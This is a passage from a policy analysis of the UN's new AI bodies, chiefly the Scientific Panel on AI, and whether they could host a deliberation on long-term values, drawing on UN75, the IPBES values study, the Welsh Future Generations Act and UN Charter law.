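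Governments had created the Panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on its members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine objected to one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov.

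Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Spain answered that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

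The American argument is a weak objection to this Panel, because countries cede no authority over AI to it. The argument would be stronger against a UN body that discussed values. Lovelace said her government would rather work with "like-minded nations" to develop AI "in line with our shared values". A deliberation on long-term values is most useful among people who do not share them, so it would have to include governments that the US government distrusts. No American delegate spoke in the June exchange, although the two American members take part in the Panel's work as individuals.

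### Independence from governments and companies

Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call this the climate panel's most serious independence problem, and in July they could not tell whether the AI Panel faced anything similar. A September UN press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the AI Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This would help with a brief on values, because no government could strike out a finding about its own values. But governments can more easily ignore a text they never approved. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global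 Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

The resolution also required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and it requires members to keep those disclosures up to date. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel also limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. The EU had pressed her on this, pointing out that many members have ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

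Tucker and colleagues do not doubt the members' integrity, but they object that the report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The Panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Publishing the declarations and the sums would help readers judge such allegations.

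Rules like these assume that a member can be disinterested. Someone with no shares in an AI company can be disinterested about AI's effect on wages, but everyone has convictions about what humanity should aim for. A devout Catholic and a convinced utilitarian may have nothing to disclose, and it would make no sense for either to recuse themselves. A deliberation on values needs a wide range of convictions, but the Panel's selection criteria were expertise, region and gender.

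### What the preliminary report says about values

The Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its report. Its members split into seven working groups, including one on "cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety". They met for three days in Madrid and held more than sixty meetings online. The UN (2026) released the report on 1 July, describing it as preliminary and promising a comprehensive one in 2027.

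The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says in its section on flourishing that AI systems optimised for engagement and scale "are not neutral", because they embed mainly English-speaking and global North cultural assumptions, which can marginalise most of the world's population. In its section on human rights and democracy, the report adds that language models seem to reflect the ideology of their creators, and cites a study across 37 countries in which models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. This is probably because a government that controls its press also controls much of the text about itself in the models' training data.

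More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. If its answers reflect the assumptions of a few developers or governments about how to live, those assumptions could spread widely without anyone discussing them. Barrett and Schmidt feared something similar from a single very powerful system.

But the evidence in the flourishing section is narrower than the opening claim. Much of it is about languages. People speak more than 7,000, but developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such errors could kill a patient, but they concern accuracy, and a model that spoke perfect Tigrinya could still assume that a young woman should put her career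 before her parents' wishes.

The members do not define flourishing. Most of the section's other findings are about harms, such as AI-generated images of child abuse and chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts, and people can agree that these are bad without agreeing on what a good life is. Companion chatbots are harder to judge. The Panel reports that they can relieve loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact does, but also create risks of dependency and manipulation. Even with perfect data on both effects, people would disagree about whether someone content with an artificial friend is flourishing, because they disagree about what friendship is for.

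The Panel lists AI's impact on flourishing and autonomy among its evidence gaps, writing that the evidence "is still emerging". Researchers have snapshots, such as engagement figures, documented harms and case studies, but not "the cumulative trajectory", and they have a poor understanding of how millions of private conversations together change a society. A slow shift in what people value would be a cumulative change of this kind. Better studies could detect it, but they could not establish whether it was an improvement.

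The Panel considers structured dialogue between leading AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and finds the existing summits and conferences "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting that dialogue continuously and inclusively. This supports some UN role in convening a deliberation, and a continuous platform would be a large improvement on two days a year. But the Panel is discussing how to govern AI, in a section on managing the technology and making it reliable, and the dialogue it describes does not include the public.

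### Is the report neutral?

The Panel has not kept strictly to its own rule. Its members call a move from moderating content to regulating the design of whole systems the "most urgent governance shift required", which is effectively a recommendation. They also write that current models "exclude and discriminate against" many cultures. Words like "discriminate" and "marginalise" both describe a situation and condemn it, so the Panel is doing more than reporting data. It would be difficult to write about these subjects without such words, and few readers will object to the values involved.

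The co-chairs go further when they speak for themselves. Ressa told governments in June that the moment required courage and that she hoped they would act. UN News' *'The science is here'* reports that Guterres told them "do not wait" at the launch. Advocacy is part of a Secretary-General's job, but it is riskier for a co-chair because a government that dislikes the message may start to distrust the evidence.

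In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) finds another value judgement in the report's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who build them. He argues that this attempt at neutrality is itself political and that policymakers who rely on the report will overlook those people too. He overstates the case somewhat, since the report also attributes harm to design decisions, as he acknowledges, and mentions the ideology of models' creators. But the definition would be an awkward starting point for studying whose values AI systems reflect, because any such study has to begin with the people who make them.

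Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel gives so much more attention to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. The Panel did not explain how it ranked its subjects, though there may be good reasons for that emphasis. Tucker and colleagues also complain that the Panel's members smoothed over their disagreements, although documenting them is part of the Panel's task. Ressa had already described this problem from the inside, telling the Assembly that when forty scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A discussion of long-term values would benefit more from a good account of where people disagree, and why, than from a list of what they all accept.

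### Describing, mapping and judging

A body can describe what people value, map the consequences of rival values, or judge between them. The Panel's rule treats these very differently.

Describing values is ordinary empirical work, done through surveys, interviews and the study of laws and religious texts. Researchers can establish that most people in a country believe something without judging whether the belief is right. The intergovernmental panel on biodiversity has used this approach to assess how people value nature.

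Mapping means working out what follows from a value. Climate economists do this when they compare future damage with present costs. They use a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which they reduce the value of anything that happens later. Suppose that warming will cause a trillion dollars of damage in a hundred years. Preventing it is worth up to about $370 billion today at a discount rate of 1 percent, but less than $8 billion at 5 percent. The choice of rate depends partly on forecasts of economic growth, but also on the ethical question of whether the welfare of people born later should count for less. An assessor can present both figures and explain the ethical view behind each.

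Judging means saying which view is right, for example that a person's date of birth should make no difference. Many philosophers hold that view, and they may be correct, but a non-prescriptive body cannot adopt it.

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the climate panel's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a way of dealing with this in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people often revise a goal once they learn what it takes to reach it. A government might commit to a strict limit on warming and then discover that the cheapest route requires planting energy crops on land that now grows food. It could then choose a more expensive route or reconsider the limit. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore reject the common view that politicians should fix the goals and experts should only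 find the means. They also reject the idea that experts should settle policy, values included.

In their model, assessors are mapmakers. They set out several routes, each with its goal, means and side effects, and state which values each route depends on. The public and its politicians discuss the map and choose a route. Assessors then study what happened and revise the map. A non-prescriptive body can do all of this. It can also give conditional advice, such as "if you want this, you will need that", and point out when two of a government's stated goals conflict. These tasks are a large part of what reasoned deliberation requires.

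The model works less well for humanity's ultimate aims. Economists can estimate what a carbon tax would do by 2050, but nobody can estimate how settling other planets would change human life over ten thousand years, so the most important parts of the map would be blank. Some people also hold values that do not depend on consequences. A list of side effects will not persuade someone who believes that altering the human body offends God. Mapmakers also choose which routes to draw, and a government is unlikely to take a route that the experts left out. This makes the complaint about the Panel's unexplained priorities more serious.

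### A brief on whose values AI systems reflect

The Holy See came close to requesting such a brief in the June exchange. Its delegate, drawing on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, said people must examine "what vision of the human person and society" a system's data and models contain. Ressa replied that the Panel had read and discussed the encyclical.

The Panel could write the brief on values without anyone's permission, since the resolution lets Panel members choose their subjects. So far they plan to cover other subjects, including the environment, child safety, whether existing rules on AI work, and AI in space, courts and financial markets. Their first brief, published on 21 September 2026, is on the risk of people losing control of AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal. It covers whether people can keep AI under their direction at all, while a brief on values would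 cover whose direction that should be. The list of subjects is open-ended, and the Panel also "stands ready to take on new tasks" from governments.

The table gives invented examples of sentences for the brief.

| Possible sentence | Kind of statement | Within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|
| "On family duties, this model's answers are closest to those of survey respondents in these five countries." | Description | Yes |
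| "If developers give every person's view equal weight, the most populous countries will dominate the result." | Mapping | Yes |
| "If governments want speakers of small languages to be served equally well, developers will need more data in those languages." | Conditional advice | Yes, if the goal really is left open |
| "Current models marginalise most of the world's cultures." | Description with a judgement built in | Doubtful, though the Panel has already written something similar |
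| "Where local custom conflicts with human rights, AI systems should follow human rights." | Judgement | No |

The mapping would be the most valuable part. For example, a developer might want a model to reflect what people around the world think. If every person counts equally, India has about a thousand times as much influence as Estonia. The General Assembly's rule of counting every country equally would instead give one Estonian as much influence as about a thousand Indians.

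The developer could instead let each country adapt its own version, as Gabon's minister suggested in Geneva. No country would outvote another, but whoever controlled the adaptation would decide for the country's minorities. The Panel reports that states have growing incentives to shape models' outputs. If each user chose instead, nobody would be overruled, but people might hear mostly their own opinions, and the Panel has linked chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs to severe mental health incidents.

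The panel's members could set out these four options in a brief, with the evidence on each, but they could not say which is fairest. They could add that most governments have ratified human rights treaties that rule out some of the options, which is a fact about law, but not that the treaties are right. The brief would therefore not settle the conflict between rights and local tradition that speakers in Geneva left unexplored. With the brief, people could at least argue about the same four options instead of making unrelated speeches.

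### Could the Panel convene?

The Panel has no mandate to bring parties together to deliberate on values. Its members may study such questions, because philosophers, anthropologists and pollsters have produced a great deal of research on what people value. But the subject must be an opportunity, risk or impact of AI, and judging between values would break the rule against prescription. Participants in a deliberation must be allowed to reach conclusions, even if those conclusions remain open to revision.

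Participation in the Panel is narrow, with forty experts who may consult others informally. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a way to consult experts and other stakeholders more widely, which could in time include religious or citizens' groups. The Panel has no representation for people not yet born. When Indonesia's delegate asked about an "intergenerational perspective", he meant the differences between living generations, from baby boomers to today's children. Ressa answered that the report had not specifically addressed even those differences, though it does recommend adapting lessons about AI to people's ages.

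The Panel has the best method of any body examined so far. Members write together, and any of them can challenge a sentence, supply further evidence or refuse to support it. Before publication, each member could approve the whole report or have a disagreement recorded at the end. No member had a veto, and none recorded a disagreement. The members also expect to correct themselves as evidence accumulates. This is much closer to an exchange of reasons than a series of three-minute speeches is. Evidence resolves many disputes among scientists but would resolve fewer about ultimate aims. Forty people who disagreed about those aims might have to publish several conclusions side by side, which the Panel has not yet tried.

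The Panel's funding is uncertain. The Secretariat supports it from existing resources, and the Panel's staff wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without donors. In his speech to the Assembly, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings because the one in Madrid had been so productive. The Assembly may also change the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue at the Compact's review in 2027.

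Governments must listen to the Panel once a year, when it presents its report at the Dialogue, but they do not have to answer it. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), urges the Dialogue's new co-chairs to use the Panel's work to guide their consultations. The co-chairs may do so, but the resolution does not list the Panel's reports among the things they are to take into account.

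## Three earlier exercises that asked about values or the future

None of the UN's new bodies has yet asked people what they value, but three earlier exercises asked about values or the future. In 2020 the UN questioned more than a million people about the future they wanted. In 2022 governments approved an expert study of the different ways people value nature. In 2014 Wales held a national conversation about life in 2050, then passed a law with long-term goals.

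Organisers often call such exercises conversations or dialogues, even when nobody deliberates. Some only consult, collecting people's views and then deciding what to do with them. Others map the values people hold, as the Panel could do for AI. Organisers can do both well without anyone having to reconsider their views.

### UN75: a million answers

Guterres launched UN75, a consultation for the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, in January 2020. It was his own initiative, and governments separately negotiated a declaration for the anniversary. A special office under Fabrizio Hochschild, one of Guterres's senior officials, ran the consultation for a year with help from outside funders. People from every member state took part, more than 1.5 million in all, according to the office's final report, *Shaping Our Future Together* (United Nations, 2021).

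Most of them filled in a one-minute survey, which was open to everyone and available in 64 languages. The office analysed 1,220,848 responses. People also registered more than 3,500 group discussions in over 120 countries and sent in about 1,200 summaries. Two polling organisations, Pew and Edelman, questioned another 50,000 people in 50 countries. Their samples were chosen to be representative, although in twelve countries Edelman's sample represented only people with internet access. The office added a study of the media in 70 countries and a review of research in the UN's six official languages.

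In the survey question closest to long-term values, the office asked people to picture the world in 25 years and choose up to three things they would most want to see. It offered eleven answers, each beginning with "more", "less", "better" or "greater", including less conflict, more employment opportunities, better access to healthcare and more respect for human rights. People could also write in their own.

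These are mostly priorities. Someone who ticks "more employment opportunities" may believe work gives life meaning or may just need the wages, and the office could not tell which. The options on equality and human rights come closer to ultimate values, but respondents did not have to explain why equality matters or how much prosperity they would give up for it. The other questions were about global trends, cooperation between countries, recovery from the pandemic and whether people would be better off in 2045. In an optional last question, respondents could give the Secretary-General advice in up to 140 characters.

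Greater environmental protection came first, with 36 percent, followed by healthcare and human rights with 30 percent each. In the most developed countries, 47 percent chose the environment and 17 percent chose jobs, compared with 28 and 31 percent in the least developed countries. Hochschild nevertheless wrote that the UN was finding "a world strikingly united in its answers". The survey is weak evidence of that unity, because hardly anyone opposes better healthcare. People are more likely to disagree about what to give up for it, and the office did not ask about that.

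Respondents also chose whether to take part. A third lived in sub-Saharan Africa and only a ninth in eastern and south-eastern Asia, which has about twice as many people. Nearly half were between 16 and 30, and 58 percent had studied beyond secondary school. Weighting each region by its population changes the main result little. The environment would still come first, and human rights would overtake healthcare, which it trailed by only about a thousand votes. Correcting for the kind of person who answers a UN survey is much harder. The representative polls are a partial check at best, since Pew, for example, concentrated on threats and on opinions of the UN.

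The group discussions had more potential. A group of young people in Syria said they wanted to be able to sleep at night knowing they would be alive the next morning, which explains their wish for peace far better than a tick beside "less conflict". But in April 2020 the office brought the discussion questions closer to those in the survey so that it could compare the results. Analysts in Geneva then sorted the summaries under the twelve commitments in the governments' anniversary declaration, such as "protect our planet" and "build trust", with two extra categories for the pandemic and international cooperation. Under each heading they recorded the solutions people had proposed. This was a sensible way to handle a thousand summaries, but it left no obvious place for arguments about what people ought to want.

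The timing limited what participants could influence. Governments reached consensus on their declaration in July 2020, when they had seen only early findings from April. IISD's *UN75 Initiative Presents Final Report, Enters New Stage* confirms that the office then matched people's ideas to commitments governments had already adopted. The results later informed *Our Common Agenda*, as did advice from prominent thinkers, young people, companies and civil society.

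UN75 therefore came near the start of the process that led to the Pact, the Declaration and the UN's new AI bodies, though its contribution is hard to isolate. The survey had no question about duties to future generations. Participants who asked for a revised Charter or a more representative Security Council have so far got neither. Guterres had to respond to the governments' twelve commitments but not to the participants. They can at least check the office's work, because UNDP, the UN's development agency, offers the full survey data for download.

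### How a biodiversity panel came to study values

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is the closest precedent for the Panel. Governments founded it in 2012, two years after the General Assembly asked the UN's environment agency to get it started, and by 2022 it had 139 member states. Four UN agencies support it, but it is independent. IPBES instructs its authors, in the guide it gives them, to evaluate existing knowledge without doing new primary research, and to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. The Panel has much the same rules.

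IPBES acquired its mandate to study values slowly. Its member governments agreed to explore the subject in December 2013, and their work programme, in a copy circulated by the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), lists it under the modest heading "policy support tools and methodologies". In 2015 they sent the plan for the study back for revision, after an open review by governments and others. They approved the plan in 2016, though IISD reported that the launch still depended on funding, and approved the study itself in 2018. BES-Net's *Methodological assessment regarding the diverse conceptualization of multiple values of nature* sets out most of these steps.

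So governments had commissioned a study of how to identify and measure values. This was easier to accept than a study of which values people should hold, and it suited a body whose job is to help officials use evidence. The main study took 82 experts four years (Joshi 2022, *Making Visible the Diverse Values of Nature*). Meanwhile, a separate group of experts worked on including values in all of the platform's other reports.

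Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022) observe in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* that "value" can mean a principle, a preference, a priority or a number. They therefore distinguish several things that officials tend to treat as one. The table applies their classification to a river.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World-view | How people perceive and act upon the world | People and the river belong to one living whole |
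| Knowledge system | A body of knowledge, practices and beliefs | Hydrology, or what fishing families know about the spawning season |
| Broad value | A moral principle or life goal | Justice, freedom, prosperity |
| Specific value, instrumental | Importance as a means to something else | The river supplies food |
| Specific value, relational | Importance of a relationship | People feel at home in the valley |
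| Specific value, intrinsic | Importance independent of people | The fish are worth protecting for their own sake |
| Value indicator | A measure or description of importance | Tonnes of fish, money, visits to a shrine |

A deliberation on humanity's ultimate aims would mainly concern broad values and the world-views behind them, but most official methods start with indicators. Pascual and colleagues found more than fifty methods for valuing nature, and they criticise governments for relying on a narrow set of values, mainly those that markets can price.

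They also explain what to do when values conflict. Some values share a unit, so an official can compare the cost of a dam with its income. Others have different units but can be mapped together, so planners can see what they would lose by choosing one site over another. A third group can't be compared at all. A mine may bring jobs and destroy a sacred place, and to the people who worship there, no number of jobs makes up for the loss. In such cases, the authors suggest that decision-makers consider both side by side, for instance in respectful discussions with the people affected.

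Pascual and colleagues draw a related distinction that helps in judging UN75. Officials can add up individual answers, or they can let a group form and express its values together. Adding up answers is more common in policy, but it may overlook minorities. Group discussion can make decisions more legitimate when the facts are uncertain and the values contested. Pascual and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, since surveys and discussions can inform each other.

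### Governments negotiate a description

Governments approve IPBES summaries line by line, as they do the climate panel's. In July 2022 they met in Bonn and spent six sessions over three days on the values study. *Summary of the Ninth Session of the Plenary* (Tsioumanis, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over whether to mention rights of nature, such as legal rights for a river or a mountain. Some delegations objected to any mention because the term might cause confusion, while others considered the idea crucial. The governments eventually agreed to mention such rights as examples.

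The second dispute was about "degrowth", the view that societies should aim for well-being without economic growth. Some governments wanted the definition to emphasise lower consumption in the global North and a transfer of wealth to the South. Others found this divisive. After a long debate they agreed on a more neutral description, which referred to using fewer materials and sharing wealth fairly. On the final day the delegates approved the summary with a standing ovation. Morocco said it could only "take note" of the report, the same phrase that governments chose two years later for the Envoy.

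The delegates had to agree only on how to describe people who think that rivers have rights or that economies should stop growing, not on whether those people are right. Even so, the talks ran late into the night. Their agreement gives the study a standing that an expert report lacks. Unai Pascual, one of its co-chairs, says in Future Earth's *IPBES Report* that the 139 member countries now own it too.

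The authors did take sides, calling for a shift away from short-term, individual and material gains towards "sustainability-aligned values" such as responsibility, stewardship and justice. They can defend this as conditional advice, because governments had already adopted the Sustainable Development Goals and a vision of living in harmony with nature by 2050. But it means that the largest question, which goals to pursue, was settled before they began. They recommend spaces where people can "deliberate, develop and shift societal goals", but only if the new goals fit the agreed ones, which would rule out a participant's conclusion that prosperity should come first.

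Within those limits, the authors compare four routes to a sustainable future without choosing between them: a green economy, degrowth, stewardship of the Earth, and the protection of nature. Supporters of these routes disagree about whether people need growth to prosper or should learn to be content with enough. The authors also do not rank the different ways of relating to nature, and they found little evidence on which methods of valuation lead to better results for people or wildlife.

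It was not clear in 2022 whether governments would use the study, and fewer than 5 percent of published valuation studies report any effect on a policy decision. Writing values into law does not guarantee that governments will act on them either. Ecuador and Bolivia put *buen vivir*, an Andean idea of living well together and with nature, into their constitutions, but Pascual and colleagues warn that a government can use such a principle to justify development plans it already had.

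### The Wales We Want

The Welsh Government asked the public about the future while it was preparing a law on the subject. In February 2014 Peter Davies, its Commissioner for Sustainable Futures, began a year-long pilot called The Wales We Want. According to Cardiff University's *The future we want, within our limits* (2015), a minister had initiated the pilot, so it had political support from the start and its results could inform the bill.

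Davies asked families, schools, businesses and communities one open question: what Wales do you want in 2050 and beyond? EAUC, a sustainability network for universities and colleges, reported that people replied by email, postcard and social media, on the radio, at village-hall events and in organised group conversations. About a hundred recruits called Futures' Champions put questions to groups such as young farmers' clubs and the Women's Institute, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer.

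The quality of these conversations must have varied. For one contribution, recorded in Sustainable Wales' *National Conversation* (2014), a small charity interviewed six people: a landowner with a green business, two winners of the Wales Book of the Year award, someone who worked with homeless people, a theatre director and a manager from a planned tidal power scheme. They were not a cross-section of the country.

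The Welsh question was much more open than the one in UN75, because nobody had to choose from a list. It was also easier to answer than a question about humanity's aims would be, since people knew Wales and many could picture their own children living there in 2050.

Davies published his interim report in July 2014, on the day the bill entered the Welsh legislature. According to the announcement carried by Welsh Icons, the conversation had by then "informed and shaped" the bill's goals. The bill had six goals at that stage: prosperity, resilience, better health, greater equality, cohesive communities, and a vibrant culture with a thriving Welsh language. Legislators added a seventh, a globally responsible Wales. The bill became law on 29 April 2015, according to the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015).

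It is uncertain how far the public shaped these goals. The strongest claims that they did come from the people who ran the conversation, though Cardiff University also writes that it helped. Four or five months is a short time to gather opinions, analyse them and draft a law, and civil servants probably had most of the goals in mind already. Davies (2014), in *National Conversation helps to shape legislation*, promised a second phase with more work on long-term challenges and on the measures of progress that matter to people. But the report from that phase came out only in March 2015, weeks before the Act became law, so it was more likely to affect how officials applied the goals than what the goals were.

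Even so, the Welsh exercise led to legal duties, which UN75 did not. OECD's *The Future Generations Act and Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* explains that the Act requires public bodies to consider the long-term impact of their decisions, and that a Future Generations Commissioner speaks up for people not yet born. The order of events was also better than at the UN, because the Welsh commissioner took office after a public conversation and a vote on goals, and can appeal to both. The Envoy could appeal only to a Declaration that diplomats negotiated among themselves.

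One of the Act's seven goals settles a real question of value by making it law that the Welsh language should thrive. In Geneva, the president of Estonia worried about small languages in the age of AI. The Act is less helpful when goals conflict. A new road might make Wales more prosperous but less resilient, and a postcard asking for both gives little help to the official who has to decide whether to build it.

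If the government agrees, people in Wales could revise the goals after living with them for a decade, a chance few consultations offer. Sustainable Wales expected the commissioner to draw on further public conversations from time to time. The commissioner's office wrote in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) that people are "rightly proud" of their shared vision. The full *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) recommends a review of the Act that must include a new public dialogue on the Wales people want.

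### Who consulted, who mapped and who deliberated

UN75 was a very large consultation. Some of its 3,500 discussions were probably real deliberations, but the summaries that reached the UN were mainly lists of solutions, so nobody can tell whether anyone changed their mind. IPBES mapped values well. Its experts no doubt argued for four years, but about how to classify and measure them, while the governments in Bonn bargained over wording. Wales consulted the public, with some deliberation in village halls, and then passed a law.

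None of the organisers of these three exercises brought together people with opposed values, gave them time to answer each other and then recorded who had changed their views and why. This need not be expensive. UN75's volunteers could have asked the one-minute survey questions before and after each discussion. Assemblies of randomly selected citizens are a more demanding way to do it.

Two cases in the IPBES study come closer. In northern Japan, rice farmers and people who wanted to protect wild geese disagreed about a marsh and the fields around it. An association that could talk to both sides brought them together to learn about each other's aims. They agreed to flood the paddies in winter, which suited the geese and let the farmers sell their rice at a higher price. In Canada, the organisation responsible for nuclear waste met strong public resistance to options designed by scientists.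 It spent twenty years working with Indigenous knowledge holders and with communities that had volunteered to take part, and public support improved.

Both groups had a definite decision to make about a particular place, and in Japan both sides gained something. People discussing humanity's ultimate aims would have neither advantage. The twenty years in Canada also suggest that a two-day conference is too short for deliberating on long-term values.

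### What the Envoy, the Panel and the Dialogue would need

An Envoy could repeat UN75 without a new resolution, since Guterres launched the original himself, but would lack the capacity to do so alone. UN75 had its own office and relied on UN staff in many countries, more than 30,000 movements and community groups, and several universities and polling firms. An Envoy with five posts would have to borrow most of this and find donors for the rest. It might be wiser to collect the results of national discussions, such as the citizen-led debates in Norway about the nation's wealth that SOIF mentions. This would also fit the Envoy's task of helping institutions share lessons. To learn about values, the Envoy would also have to ask harder questions than UN75 did, such as what people would refuse to give up for greater prosperity.

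The Panel is best placed to repeat the IPBES study, and could start sooner than IPBES did. Governments choose what IPBES assesses, so it took from 2013 to 2018 to get permission for the study. The Panel's members need only agree among themselves on a subject, as long as it is AI. But there are forty of them, half the number who worked on the IPBES study of the values of nature, and they have many other subjects to cover. They would need help from anthropologists, historians and scholars of religion.

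They would also need to interpret their mandate broadly. IPBES counts Indigenous and local knowledge as evidence, including what people pass on orally. The Panel is supposed to analyse "existing research". A strict reading of that phrase might exclude such knowledge, though it may be the best record of what matters to the cultures that AI models neglect. Without government approval of its reports, the Panel would lack the shared ownership that Pascual describes. It could partly compensate by inviting governments and others to comment on the outline, as IPBES did in its open review.

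The Dialogue's official text, the common understandings due before the Compact's review, has not been written yet. Davies also had an official text still to be written, but UN75 did not. The Dialogue's second session is in May 2027, so its co-chairs have about as much time as Davies had before his interim report. They could ask governments and civil society groups to put one open question to people at home, perhaps "What do you want AI to be for in 2050?", and then discuss the answers in New York.

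This would be a consultation, and the co-chairs already have the authority to gather stakeholders' contributions. They would again need donors to fund partners to ask the question and staff to read the replies. Davies had about a hundred champions for a country of three million people. At that ratio, a worldwide exercise would need more than a quarter of a million, so a pilot in a few willing countries is more realistic. To get closer to deliberation, the co-chairs could send the strongest disagreements back to the groups for a second round before the review. They could also publish a reply to the participants, which the resolution neither requires nor prevents.

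## How the mandates could be extended, and who would have to agree

The Dialogue's co-chairs could put one open question to the public next year without anyone's permission. A standing discussion of humanity's long-term aims would need a wider mandate than any of the new bodies has. International law is only a small obstacle, because the General Assembly can give a body almost any subject. Finding enough governments that want this subject would be harder, since they have just promised to be stricter about new mandates and the UN is short of money.

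Suppose a few governments ask the UN to deliberate on whether humanity's future should include digital minds with moral standing. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as a conscious AI system or a working copy of a human brain. It would have moral standing if its interests counted for their own sake, as a person's do, so that switching it off might wrong it. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible. If they are, companies could make billions of copies, which later generations could hardly undo if deleting a mind amounted to killing it. The question suits the long reflection better than most, but a budget committee would find it unusually strange.

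### What the Charter allows

Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter sets out the Assembly's powers. Article 10 lets it discuss "any questions or any matters within the scope of the present Charter" and make recommendations to governments. Article 13 requires it to start studies that promote cooperation in the political, economic, social, cultural, educational and health fields. Article 22 lets it set up whatever subsidiary organs it considers necessary. The Assembly could therefore debate digital minds, commission a study of them and create a committee to continue the discussion.

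Since 1945, governments have used the General Assembly to adopt new aims, including the Sustainable Development Goals, and to make moral judgements. In March 2026 it declared the trafficking and enslavement of Africans the gravest crime against humanity, by 123 votes to 3 with 52 abstentions, according to a voting record kept by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. These precedents count against the objection that humanity's ultimate aims are outside the Charter's scope. That objection could draw on Article 1, which describes the UN as a centre for harmonising what nations do to attain "these common ends", meaning peace, friendly relations, cooperation and human rights. An opponent might read this to mean that the founders settled the ends in 1945 and left the UN to coordinate the means.

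Article 2(7), on domestic jurisdiction, is not much of a barrier to discussion either. South Africa invoked it for decades against debates on apartheid, but the Assembly held them anyway.

The Secretary-General has less freedom. Under the Charter he is the UN's chief administrative officer, performs the tasks that governments give him, and may alert the Security Council to threats to peace. Secretaries-General have also run surveys of world opinion and appointed envoys for good causes on their own authority, though no article of the Charter mentions either. Governments have mostly tolerated this, but a Secretary-General can't commit the regular budget without the Assembly's approval.

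### Implied powers and their limit

A body can sometimes do things that its founding text does not mention. The leading case began in 1948, when gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to its staff. The Charter had no provision on this.

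In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN could bring claims for injuries to its agents. The Court reasoned that the UN had a legal personality separate from its members, and that its rights depended on its purposes and functions. Those functions included sending people into dangerous places, which it could not do effectively if fifty-eight foreign ministries had to act together whenever somebody was hurt. The members must therefore have given it the capacity to bring claims itself. On this reasoning, the UN has powers that the Charter confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

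This doctrine covers the methods a body needs to do its work, but not new subjects. The Dialogue's co-chairs may circulate papers or hold preparatory meetings, because they could hardly run the Dialogue otherwise. The doctrine doesn't let them add the question of whether humanity should share its future with digital minds, because they can discuss cooperation on AI without asking it.

The Court explained the limit in 1996. Three years earlier the World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency, had asked it whether a state that used nuclear weapons would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. According to one of the judges, the WHO's own legal counsel had repeatedly warned that the question was outside the agency's competence. The Court agreed, by eleven votes to three, and declined to answer.

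The International Court of Justice (1996) explained that states have general competence, but an international organisation has only the powers that states gave it for particular purposes. Lawyers call this the principle of speciality. The WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but whether the weapons are legal "in no way determines" what doctors must do for the victims. The Court contrasted the agencies' limited powers with the UN's "powers of general scope". It declined to answer the WHO's question about legality, but on the same day it answered a similar one from the General Assembly.

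Judge Weeramantry, one of the dissenters, thought this too narrow. The United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, a summary of the case, records his argument that planning and prevention are part of any health authority's work, so the agency needed to know the law on the greatest man-made threat to health. Supporters of a wide mandate for the Dialogue could similarly argue that governing AI well requires some idea of what AI is for.

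These cases concerned organisations with their own treaties. The Assembly created the Dialogue and the Panel and can rewrite their terms, and a court is unlikely to hear a complaint about what they discuss. But diplomats make much the same argument when they think a chair has gone too far, so the Court's test is a good guide to the objections. The test is whether the answer to a question would change the work that governments gave the body to do.

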